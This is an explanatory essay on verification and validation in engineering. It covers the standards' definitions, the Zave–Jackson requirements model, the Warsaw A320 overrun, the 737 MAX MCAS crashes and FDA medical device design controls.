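# Verification and validation in systems engineering, and whether validation requires understanding the design

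## What verification and validation mean

Verification and validation, often abbreviated V&V, are two kinds of checks that engineers do on a product before people rely on it. A product can pass one and fail the other, so aircraft makers, space agencies, software firms and medical device makers do both.

In *Software Engineering*, the software engineer Barry Boehm (1979) describes an order-processing system whose programmers did beautiful work by the standards of the day, building the program from the top down in orderly layers. But they had not spent enough effort on deciding what the "top" was, that is, what the whole system had to do for the people handling the orders. The finished system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced. Boehm gives no test results, but the program may well have met every line of its specification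 even though it left the clerks worse off.

*Verification* means showing with evidence that a product meets its written specification. *Validation* means showing with evidence that it serves its intended use, for its real users, in its real environment. The order-processing system failed validation, regardless of whether it passed verification. Conversely, a cable two centimetres shorter than the drawing allows fails verification, even if it reaches the socket.

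A *requirement* is a statement of what should be true in the world once the product is in use, such as "orders reach the warehouse the same day". A *specification* is a statement of what the product itself must do, in terms that someone can check, such as "the program places each order in the warehouse queue within ten seconds". Engineers often use the two words interchangeably, as do several of the standards below, and this causes trouble. Boehm quotes a failed specification from a 1961 paper by W. A. Hosier, which says that the program "shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." This expresses a real wish, but no test could show that a program had fulfilled it. Eighteen years later, Boehm's students wrote about recent projects around Los Angeles whose specifications still contained phrases like "appropriate response".

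### The slogan and the remark behind it

Most engineers learn the distinction as a play on words: validation is the question "am I building the right product?" and verification is the question "am I building the product right?" The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits this wording to Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). Boehm had already published a conference paper with nearly the same title, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979), so the pairing probably goes back to the late 1970s.

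Boehm's *Software Engineering* explains better than the slogan why the distinction between verification and validation matters. Boehm starts from a dictionary definition of engineering, on which the engineer makes matter and energy "useful to man", and applies it to computers. By that definition, Boehm argues, engineers who accept an arbitrary set of specifications and turn them into a correct program are "not discharging our full responsibility as software engineers." They must also help to develop an appropriate set of specifications and make sure that the resulting software does something useful. Boehm concludes that software engineers have to learn some psychology and economics as well as computer science. On a narrower view of the job, the customer is responsible for the specification, and the engineer only has to make the program match it.

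The terms *verification* and *validation* are easy to confuse, and the words themselves give little help. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) derives *verification* from the Latin *veritas*, truth, and *validation* from *valere*, to be worth. Radboud University's *Verification and validation* argues that computer scientists have the two names the wrong way round, because whether physical reality conforms to a formula is a question about truth.

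### Definitions in the standards

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) maintains the main standard on verification and validation, IEEE 1012. Its definition of validation has changed a great deal since the first edition. That edition (IEEE, 1986) defined verification as determining whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation as evaluating the software at the end of development "to ensure compliance with software requirements." Both activities compare a product with a document, so a program that complied with bad written requirements for the order-processing system would have passed validation in the 1986 sense.

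By the 1998 edition, the standard covered whether the software "satisfies its intended use and user needs", and later editions kept that wording. For validation, the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) requires evidence that the software satisfies the system requirements allocated to it, solves the right problem, and satisfies its intended use and user needs. "Solving the right problem" includes modelling physical laws correctly and using the proper assumptions about the surrounding system. IEEE also added a disclaimer that following the standard does not automatically secure the mission's objectives or prevent loss of life. The current edition, 1012-2024, was approved in November 2024 and published in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It covers systems and hardware as well as software, and still includes both conformance to requirements and satisfaction of intended use and user needs. "Validated" may therefore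 mean much less in a 1980s report on a program than it would today.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard for system life cycles, defines verification and validation as separate processes. Verification produces objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation produces objective evidence that the system, when in use, achieves its mission objectives and meets its stakeholders' requirements in its intended environment.

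*Product Verification*, a section of NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook, describes how verification and validation tests differ in practice. A verification test checks the system against the approved requirements. Engineers and technicians usually run it, with instruments, in a controlled setting where they can trace a failure to its cause. A validation test checks the system against the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use the system on a real mission. Typical users run it under realistic or simulated conditions.

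NASA lists the same four methods for verification and validation: analysis, demonstration, inspection and test. The physical act can be identical, and the difference lies in what the engineers compare the product with. The entries on inspection share an example, a safety pin that should carry a red flag reading "Remove Before Flight". Looking for the flag because a requirement mentions it is verification, while looking for it because the people who will handle the pin expect it is validation. The examples for demonstration differ a little more. A pilot verifies a cockpit by showing in a mock-up that all the controls are within reach, as required, and validates it by performing flight tasks in low light to find out whether the controls are readable.

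NASA's companion section, *Product Validation*, warns under the heading "Pass Verification but Fail Validation?" that a system sometimes completes verification and then fails in a critical phase of validation, which delays development and forces extensive rework. To prevent this, NASA advises writing a solid concept of operations early, planning for user involvement, and talking to stakeholders often. After such a failure, the team may have to redesign the system or negotiate with the customer about what it can still correct, and some projects are cancelled. NASA names no missions in the passage and gives no estimate of frequency beyond "sometimes", but it does treat the problem as an ordinary engineering risk that projects should plan for.

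### Validating requirements and validating products

In civil aviation, "validation" usually means something different. Under ARP4754, the industry guidance on developing aircraft and their systems, engineers validate the requirements by showing that they are correct and complete, then verify the built system by checking it against those requirements. Medical device rules apply "validation" to the finished device, which has to meet its users' needs in actual or simulated use. The evidence of completed validation can therefore be a set of reviewed documents for an aircraft and results from trials with nurses for a medical device.

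A diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, has room for both senses, because it attaches each activity to each stage of the work:

| Stage | Question for verification | Question for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Are the requirements defined correctly? | Are we building the right thing? |
| Design | Did we design it right? | Do we have the right design? |
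| Finished system | Did we build it right? | Did we build the right thing? |

The aviation sense is in the top right cell and the medical sense is in the bottom right. From here on, *requirements validation* means showing that the written requirements are the right ones and complete, and "validation" alone means validation of the product.

### Where each activity falls in the life cycle

Engineers often draw the development sequence as a letter V. The left side shows the descriptions, from the users' actual needs at the top, through the system specification, to the specifications of single components at the bottom. The right side shows the things built, from single components at the bottom to the delivered package at the top. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, place verification at every level of the V, between neighbouring descriptions and between each description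 and the thing built from it. The same detailed design is therefore the product when engineers check it against the overall design, and the specification when they check the code against it. Validation happens mainly at the top of the V, where someone reviews the system specification against actual needs and users try the delivered package.

Pezzè and Young add that the drawing prescribes no order of work, though many people have read it as a schedule. Steve Easterbrook, a software engineering researcher who drafted guidance for NASA's verification and validation facility in the 1990s, calls it misguided to confine validation to the beginning and end of a project. Doing so assumes that a customer can state all the requirements at the start and that they won't change, but they do. Boehm cites a sample from IBM's Santa Teresa software group, covering roughly a million program instructions a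 year, in which 25% of the average project's requirements changed during development, even though IBM had set them itself.

Waiting until after delivery to adjust a system causes problems. Boehm observes that users develop habits to get around a poor system, and that those habits are then very hard to change. In some medical information systems, doctors found the first version so unacceptable that the developers scrapped it rather than adjust it. IEEE now wants verification and validation to run in parallel with development, and NASA wants validation as early and as repeatedly as possible, since early redesign is cheaper. The work also continues after delivery, and even IEEE's 1986 edition treated any later modification as new development to be verified and validated again.

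Easterbrook defined the two terms carefully, then advised practitioners to forget the distinction. He suggested they think of a single toolbox, with tools for asking different kinds of questions about software, and learn when to use each. The National Research Council found in 1993 that software practitioners already worked this way and did not try to sort their activities into verification and validation. Easterbrook's advice is good for someone planning a project. A single simulator session can expose both a coding error and a misunderstanding about pilots, so there is no benefit in arguing over which budget should pay for it.

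The distinction between verification and validation is less helpful to someone who has to decide what a set of finished test results supports. In reply to a reader who wondered whether validation mattered, Easterbrook wrote that the root cause of most software-related accidents is a failure to validate, where the software did the wrong thing in a situation its developers should have anticipated. Easterbrook offers no figures for this, but if it is even roughly right, an organisation needs to know which of its evidence bears on the situations the product will meet. Dividing "validation" into smaller parts helps with this.

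### The reference model

The computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out such a breakdown in the 1990s. Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, dates its beginnings to a joint paper of 1992. With Carl and Elsa Gunter they condensed it into Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*. It separates five things:

- **W**, the environment assumptions: claims about the world or the users on which the specification relies.
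- **R**, the requirement: what should become true in the world.
- **S**, the specification: what the product must do at the points where it touches the world.
- **P**, the program that is meant to meet the specification.
- **M**, the programming platform: the computer that runs the program.

P and M together make up the finished product. Many products are not programs, so from here on P means the whole built design, including any platform.

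In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) uses a lift to show how they fit together (with the letter E in place of W). The requirement is that the car should travel up to the floor where someone wants it and stop there. The controller cannot observe the car directly, but it can switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Meeting the requirement also depends on facts about the lift. When the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The car can only move vertically, from one floor to the next. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it. When the motor switches off while the car is rising, the car rises another 8 inches before it stops.

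Those facts are W. Under the specification S, the controller sets the motor to "up", switches it on, waits until the sensor at the chosen floor comes on, and switches the motor off. W and S together let us work out where the car stops. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, the controller cuts the motor, and the car coasts 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch short of level. If a quarter of an inch counts as "at the floor", R holds.

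Jackson writes the relation as W, S ⊢ R, which means that R can be deduced from W and S. The deduction may use no other knowledge of the environment. If the proof needs another fact, such as that the doors are shut, an engineer has to add it to W. Much of the model's practical value comes from this requirement, because others can then see the fact and dispute it.

Suppose the brake wears and the car coasts 10 inches instead of 8. It stops 1.75 inches above the floor and somebody trips. The controller still meets S and would pass every verification test again, but the assumption in W about how far the car coasts is now false. Or suppose the lift is installed in a hospital, where porters moving a patient need the car to ignore other people's calls. W is true, the controller meets S, and the car comes whenever anyone presses a button, but R is the wrong requirement for a hospital.

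In these terms, verification shows that P satisfies S. Validation by argument also requires that W is true, that R is right, and that W and S together imply R.

The implication is a matter of logic, so if engineers write W, S and R in a formal language, a computer can check the deduction. In favourable cases a computer can also check that P satisfies S, through *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property. No such check exists for the other two conditions. Engineers have to measure lifts, including old ones, to learn whether the car coasts 8 inches, and they have to learn from porters whether porters need priority. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), from a course at the University of Waterloo, calls the relation the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". The name is slightly misleading, because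 proving the formula validates nothing if W is false. If W contradicts itself or S, the contradiction makes the proof succeed for every R.

Jackson also gives a reason why W is never quite finished. Computer makers have built their machines so that formal descriptions of them are reliable for practical purposes, but nobody has done this for the rest of the world. Terms often have unclear boundaries, and Jackson wonders, for example, whether a cancelled flight is a flight. Any general statement about the environment may have unlimited exceptions. W also has to describe the world after the product arrives, when people will have changed their habits because of it. Predictions about this are often wrong, and then assumptions that seemed safe when they were written become false.

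Engineers can also validate a finished product by trial, without the formula, by putting it into its real setting with real users and observing whether R comes about. This tests P and the world together, so it can expose a faulty assumption that nobody wrote down. However, a trial covers only the conditions that occur during it. A month of trips in a new lift would not have shown how it behaves with worn brakes. Requirements validation in aviation relies mainly on the argument, and device validation in medicine relies mainly on the trial, which is one reason the two industries can use the same word so differently without either being careless.

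Easterbrook calls validation "extremely subjective", and Pezzè and Young write that it necessarily involves human judgment, with room for misunderstanding and disagreement. In the model, this seems more true of R than of the other parts, because people can reasonably disagree about whose convenience counts and what would be a harm. The coasting distance of a lift is as objective as anything in the specification, even though it lies outside the product.

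### Three things "understanding a design" can mean

"Understanding a design" can mean at least three things, and whether people must understand a design to validate it depends on which one.

*Understanding the need* means knowing what the product is for and what would count as harm. For the lift, it means knowing about porters, wheelchairs and people who trip. *Understanding the behaviour* means knowing what the product does in the conditions it will meet, such as a full load, a power cut or two calls at once. *Understanding the mechanism* means knowing how the parts of the design produce that behaviour, including why the controller waits for the sensor and what would change if someone moved the sensor by an inch. Radboud University lists similar questions for any artefact, with separate ones for whether it is adequate, whether it has its specified properties, and whether its structure matches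 the blueprint.

A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the other. An experienced building manager may know very well what a lift is needed for and how it behaves but have no idea what is in the control cabinet, while a technician who knows every relay in the cabinet may never have thought about what porters need.

Validation seems hopeless without understanding the need, since only someone who understands it can say whether R is right. Jackson similarly says that describing the environment, W, and reviewing the description with experts in the field is a vital way to gain the understanding that the work needs. But the model has no letter for the mechanism. It includes P only through the fact that P satisfies S, and Jackson considers it a merit of a good specification that people can reason about the requirement without mentioning the machine's properties. In theory, then,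 the machine could be a sealed box, provided that someone could show that it meets S.

In practice, verification and validation have often required some understanding of the design. For critical software, the minimum tasks in the 1986 edition of IEEE's standard include evaluating the design and the source code, which requires people who can read them. The standard has also long covered off-the-shelf products, whose buyers may know little about how they work. The 2004 edition also allowed projects to adapt the minimum tasks when automatic code generation removes a development step. But with bought components and generated code of that period, someone usually did understand the mechanism, either the vendor or the person who wrote the detailed design.

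Nobody can test a product in every condition. Pezzè and Young give the example of a one-line program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers. It has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion, and testing them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. (The textbook gives 30,000 years because of an arithmetic error.) So testers always try a sample and infer the rest. Nobody worries about that inference for the adding program, because anyone can read the line and see that it adds. Knowing how the program works justifies the inference from tested cases to untested ones. Most of the disagreement is about whether something else can justify it equally well, such as a proof, a very large number of simulated trials or a long record of use.

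The matter becomes pressing with a *machine-generated design*, which no person worked out because it came from optimization, evolutionary search or an AI model. There may be no vendor's engineer to ask about it. *Acceptance on checks alone* means using a machine-generated design because it passed stated checks, even though nobody understands its mechanism. The question for the cases that follow is whether people who understand the need and have good evidence about the behaviour can validate such a design, and what that evidence would have to include.

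## Warsaw 1993 and the Boeing 737 MAX: software that met its specification

People designed the control software in these accidents, and engineers at the manufacturers knew how it worked. It still contributed to three crashes because its designers had made some false assumptions about landings and pilots.

### Lufthansa Flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, hit an earth bank and caught fire. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died.

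An airliner has three ways to slow down after landing. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. The wheel brakes work like a car's. Spoilers and reversers can be deadly in the air: in 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. On the A320, a computer therefore kept both devices locked until sensors on the landing gear indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw (1994), in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, gives the conditions:

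| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main landing gears turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and thrust reversers.

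During the approach the crew heard three warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift close to the ground. Pilots often add speed as a reserve, and Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots extra. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that if the expected loss of airspeed doesn't happen, the aircraft lands fast and its wings keep producing lift over the runway. The control tower had reported a moderate wind from ahead and to the right, but a cold front was crossing the airfield and the wind had shifted behind the aircraft. The flight recorder shows a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, when the limit was 10. The aircraft was flying at 159 knots when it descended to 50 feet, nearly 30 knots above the reference speed for its weight.

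The pilot banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, so the right main gear touched first. The crew took this for a full touchdown and tried to brake.

| Seconds after first contact | Metres along the 2,800-metre runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main gear touches |
| 3 | 1,030 | Nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,110 | Crew selects full reverse thrust, with no effect |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left shock absorber compresses |
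| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully extended |
| about 13 | 1,830 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 | 2,890 | Aircraft hits the bank |

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, the aeronautical engineer Clive Leyman (1996) reconstructed the forces to explain why the left shock absorber took so long to compress. When the nose wheel came down, at about 149 knots, the wings were still carrying roughly 49.5 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both shock absorbers took about 12.6 tonnes. Even with the wings level, the aircraft would have taken about four seconds to slow down enough to compress both.

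The spoilers could also unlock once the wheels were spinning fast enough, but this condition was not met either. The runway was under a few millimetres of water and three of the four main tyres were badly worn. With so little weight on them, the tyres slid on the water (aquaplaning) and did not spin up. The wheel-speed condition would have been a good backup if it had failed independently of the other condition, but the fast landing on a flooded runway made both fail together.

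The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, since the crew could have abandoned the landing. It added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes, and that the operations manual gave too little information about how much runway a faster landing needs. Leyman's calculations make it hard to rank these factors. If the computer had required only one main gear and the nose gear to be on the ground, as on the later A330 and A340, the aircraft would have stopped in about 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. It would have needed about 2,350 metres without aquaplaning, and about 2,225 metres if the crew had kept to Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind. Any one of these changes would probably have prevented the overrun, and Leyman concludes that it is not useful to pick out a single cause.

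### The false assumption

In the W, S, R, P model, the case of the reversers looks like this:

- **R**: The pilot can use reverse thrust when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.
- **S**: The computer unlocks the reversers when, and only when, the sensors report that both shock absorbers are compressed.
- **W**: Both shock absorbers are compressed, and the sensors report it, when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.

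W and S together imply R, so the reasoning is sound. The program, P, also seems to have met S. *Reliability requirements*, a section of a widely used software engineering textbook, states that the inquiry showed the braking software operated according to its specification. The Polish investigators did not use those words, but they found the aircraft serviceable, and the recorded times fit the conditions.

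The fault was in W, which included the assumption that an aircraft on the runway has both shock absorbers compressed. This was false for nine seconds. The converse, that an aircraft with both shock absorbers compressed is on the runway, held, and that assumption protects people in flight.

Most software engineers learn about the accident in a simpler form. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, credits the example to Michael Jackson. In this version, the computer enables reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses from the wheels, on the false assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) teach Flight 2904 the same way in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*. The A320's reversers actually depended on the shock absorbers, not on wheel speed, but the lesson about the assumption still holds.

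In Easterbrook's lecture slides on the same subject, the requirement R is only that reverse thrust must be off unless the aircraft is moving on the runway. The A320 in Warsaw satisfied R throughout, but it failed the requirement that R leaves out, that pilots must be able to brake after landing. Whether the accident came from a false assumption or an incomplete requirement therefore depends on how engineers write R.

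Daniel Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, argues that if the requirement had referred to being on the ground rather than to sensor signals, someone might have examined the assumption that the two were equivalent. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Airbus also allowed the spoilers to deploy based on wheel speed, which suggests that its engineers already knew the shock absorbers were an imperfect sign of being on the ground. They may have lacked a good estimate of how often both signs would fail together.

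Lufthansa also allowed its pilots 20 knots of extra speed in windshear, while Airbus's manual allowed 15. Leyman estimates that the braking logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, which left a margin for gusts of 8 knots under Airbus's limit and 3 under Lufthansa's. The crew also lacked a clear description of the system. When the computer scientist Peter Ladkin rewrote the flight crew manual's account of the brakes as formal diagrams, he found ambiguities and gaps in it.

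### MCAS on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air (a high *angle of attack*), the engine housings produce extra lift, and the pilot's control column becomes too light to meet the certification rules. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

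Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The version that airlines received acted when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle-of-attack reading was too high. If the pilot corrected with the electric trim switches on the control column and the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

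Boeing knew that a sensor could fail. It relied on the pilots to notice that the stabiliser was moving when it shouldn't, to trim against it, and if necessary to cut the power to the trim motor, as in an existing emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Because of that rating, Boeing did not have to carry out the more rigorous kinds of failure analysis. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

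On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), the captain's control column began to shake around take-off, warning of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely.

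On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. By then pilots had received a bulletin about the fault, and the crew cut the power to the trim motor. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. US investigators later argued that the Ethiopian final report gave too little weight to the crew's handling, including their failure to reduce thrust.

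For MCAS, S is the rule about when to move the stabiliser and by how much, and the computer followed it in both accidents. W contained two claims: that the reading reflects the real angle of attack, and that if it doesn't, pilots will recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Since everybody knew that the first claim would sometimes be false, safety depended on the second, which was about people. (Another piece of MAX software did fall short of its specification. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display, contrary to the requirements. Lion Air had not bought the display.)

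*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) examines how Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond. Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading. The pilots therefore never faced the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude alerts that a false reading causes. They dealt with a single clear symptom, while the accident crews had several at once with no obvious common cause. The Board recommended that US regulators require manufacturers to account for all the alerts a failure can produce whenever a safety assessment relies on pilots responding quickly.

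Boeing had a warning in 2012. One of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Federal guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds.

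The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*. It found that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents. Information about it was scattered, and Boeing had not updated some of the documents when the design changed. The FAA's assessors therefore could not judge the system independently. Some thought MCAS made small corrections in rare manoeuvres, when it could make large corrections repeatedly in ordinary flight.

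### What kind of knowledge would have found the faults

In Warsaw, the missing knowledge was mostly about the physical world, specifically how much weight rests on the wheels of a fast aircraft on a flooded runway. On the MAX, it was about how pilots behave when several alarms go off and what the latest version of the design did. The contrast is imperfect, because the Warsaw accident also depended on how much speed an airline told its pilots to add.

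The A320's fault could be found without reading its code. Leyman worked independently of Airbus, using the published conditions for braking, the load needed to compress a shock absorber, and general knowledge of lift and tyres, and estimated some of the aerodynamic figures from experience. This is good evidence that someone who understands the behaviour and the environment can find such a fault without understanding the software's mechanism, but weaker evidence that they would find it, because Leyman knew where to look. The load figure is also a detail of how the landing gear works, so the fault would have been much harder to find without knowing how any of the aircraft's systems worked internally.

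More realistic testing probably wouldn't have been enough in Warsaw without that knowledge. Easterbrook points out that engineers cannot test reverse thrust in every flight condition, so someone would have had to think of combining high speed, a tailwind, a slight bank, worn tyres and standing water. Very many random simulated landings could have included that combination by chance, but they would have revealed the problem only if the simulator modelled lift and aquaplaning correctly. If its builders had assumed that wheels always spin up on landing, every simulated landing would have seemed to confirm that assumption.

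Experience in service didn't reveal the danger in time either. The aircraft that crashed had completed 6,721 flights. Daniel Jackson's rule of thumb is that it takes about 5,000 tests without a failure to claim, with 99% confidence, a failure rate below one in a thousand. Even if all 6,721 landings were perfect and future landings resembled them, the same reasoning would support a claim of only about one in 1,500, and an airline fleet makes 1,500 landings in days.

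Testing would have done much better on the MAX. An aircraft has a limited number of sensors, and a tester can feed a false value into each one without knowing the code. If Boeing had done this with the angle-of-attack sensor, in a full simulator with ordinary airline pilots, it would very likely have seen crews struggle. So thorough testing from outside could have found the worst fault in MCAS, provided that the testers knew which inputs the function used and tested the final version. An engineer who understood the mechanism would have found the fault sooner, because it was obviously worrying that one sensor could repeatedly move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. But the people at Boeing who understood the mechanism didn't act on that knowledge in time.

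The redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors and acts only once for each high reading.

### How common such faults are

Both cases fit Easterbrook's claim that most software-related accidents come from failures of validation. But famous cases are a poor guide to how often validation failures are the cause, and the few systematic counts are old.

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz classified 387 software errors that testers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Among errors where safety-related software performed the wrong function, a failure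 to recognise or understand the requirements caused about three fifths on Voyager and almost four fifths on Galileo.

These errors caused no accidents, since the testers caught them. Programmers had also removed many ordinary coding mistakes in earlier tests of single modules, which would make requirements errors seem more dominant than they were over the whole project. But the mistakes that survive until late testing are more like the ones that reach users. The study also shows that testing the parts of a system together can expose bad requirements.

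In *Out of Control* (first published in 1995), the UK's Health and Safety Executive classified 34 incidents involving industrial control systems by the stage at which the primary cause arose. Fifteen (44%) were traced to the specification, seven to changes made after commissioning, five to design and implementation, five to operation and maintenance, and two to installation and commissioning. Some of the later changes may also have involved bad assumptions, and counting those with the specification errors could bring the share above half. But 34 incidents are too few to settle the question, and not all of the control systems were software.

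The sociologist Donald MacKenzie counted deaths instead of incidents in *Computer-Related Accidental Death* (1994), and found about 1,100 worldwide up to the end of 1992. He attributed only about 3% of them to software errors and 4% to physical faults in computers. More than 90% involved problems in the interaction between people and computers. Whether these figures support Easterbrook depends on how many of the interactions the designers should have foreseen. A few large accidents can also dominate a count of deaths; the two MAX crashes alone would add 346.

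Any such count depends heavily on who assigns the causes. Someone who follows the official finding on Flight 2904 would record it as a crew error, while requirements engineers record it as a false assumption. Daniel Jackson complains that society has almost no data on the causes of software failure, and that no government agency is responsible for recording fatal accidents due to software. The evidence therefore can't support "most", but Lutz and the Health and Safety Executive do support a weaker claim, that wrong requirements and assumptions cause more of the dangerous faults that survive early testing than coding mistakes do.

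## Medical devices: validation by evidence from use

Reviewers can easily miss a wrong requirement, especially if they share its author's assumptions. US rules also require medical device manufacturers to look for such mistakes by testing the product in actual or simulated use before they sell it.

### From design controls to the 2026 regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated how companies manufacture medical devices since 1978, but its early rules did not include controls on design. *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides by Tartal, cites an estimate that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. In 1990, Congress authorised the FDA to add design controls, which took effect in June 1997.

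A new regulation replaced them on 2 February 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international quality management standard for device manufacturers, to bring US rules into line with those of other regulators, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall, though the new ones specifically require risk management. The design rules cover all devices in the two higher-risk classes and a few in the lowest, such as surgeons' gloves and any device automated with software.

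The work starts with *inputs* (clause 7.3.3), which state what the device must do and how safe and usable it must be. They must be complete, unambiguous and consistent with one another. *Outputs* (7.3.4) are the results of the design work, including drawings, acceptance criteria and the device itself. A team holds a *review* (7.3.5) at suitable stages to judge whether the design can meet its requirements.

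*Verification* (7.3.6) shows that the design outputs meet the design inputs, and *validation* (7.3.7) shows that the device meets its intended use. Manufacturers must complete validation before release and use representative product, so a hand-built prototype that differs from what the factory will make is not enough. Both activities need a written plan with methods and acceptance criteria.

### A portable device for the Coast Guard

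Tartal illustrates the stages with an imaginary device that should be "portable". Nobody can test that requirement as it stands, so the team turns it into a weight, 3 lb ± 1 kg. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so this allows anything from 0.8 to 5.2 pounds, and a reader could easily mistake it for a narrower range. The team notices the mixed units and corrects the input to 3 lb ± 1 lb. It then weighs the device on a calibrated scale, which reads 3.2 pounds.

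During a review, the team realised that lifeguards, beach patrols and the Coast Guard would use the device at the ocean. These people already carry other equipment, so a weight that is comfortable alone might be too much for them. They would also need to have the device within reach and protected from the weather. The team therefore added an input: the device had to fit in a specified emergency bag. It obtained samples of a standard Coast Guard bag and checked that the device, at 3 by 2 by 1 inches, fitted into a packed one. (A 3.2-pound object of that size would be denser than lead, so the figures are only for teaching.)

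Finally, the manufacturer put production units into emergency bags that Coast Guard personnel were using at several locations. The personnel reported that the extra weight was negligible and that having the device in the bag was necessary and important.

| Step | What the team compared | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting 3 lb ± 1 kg | The written inputs with one another | Requirements validation |
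| Weighing the device | The device with the written range | Verification |
| Identifying users at the ocean | The written inputs with the users' needs | Requirements validation |
| Fitting the device into the bag | The device with the written bag requirement | Verification |
| Carrying it on duty | The device with the users' needs | Validation |

Tartal presents the weighing as an example of an output, but it is also verification because it compares a product with a written number. Packing the bag is much closer to real use, but it is verification for the same reason.

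The Coast Guard personnel had to understand their own work, but nobody asked them how the device functions, and Tartal never mentions what it does. Their reports are evidence only about portability. If the device were a defibrillator, the manufacturer would also need evidence that its shocks help patients. That evidence could come from a clinical trial, but not from people carrying the device in a bag, and the patients in the trial would not have to understand the circuit either.

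### Where the rules call for knowledge of the design

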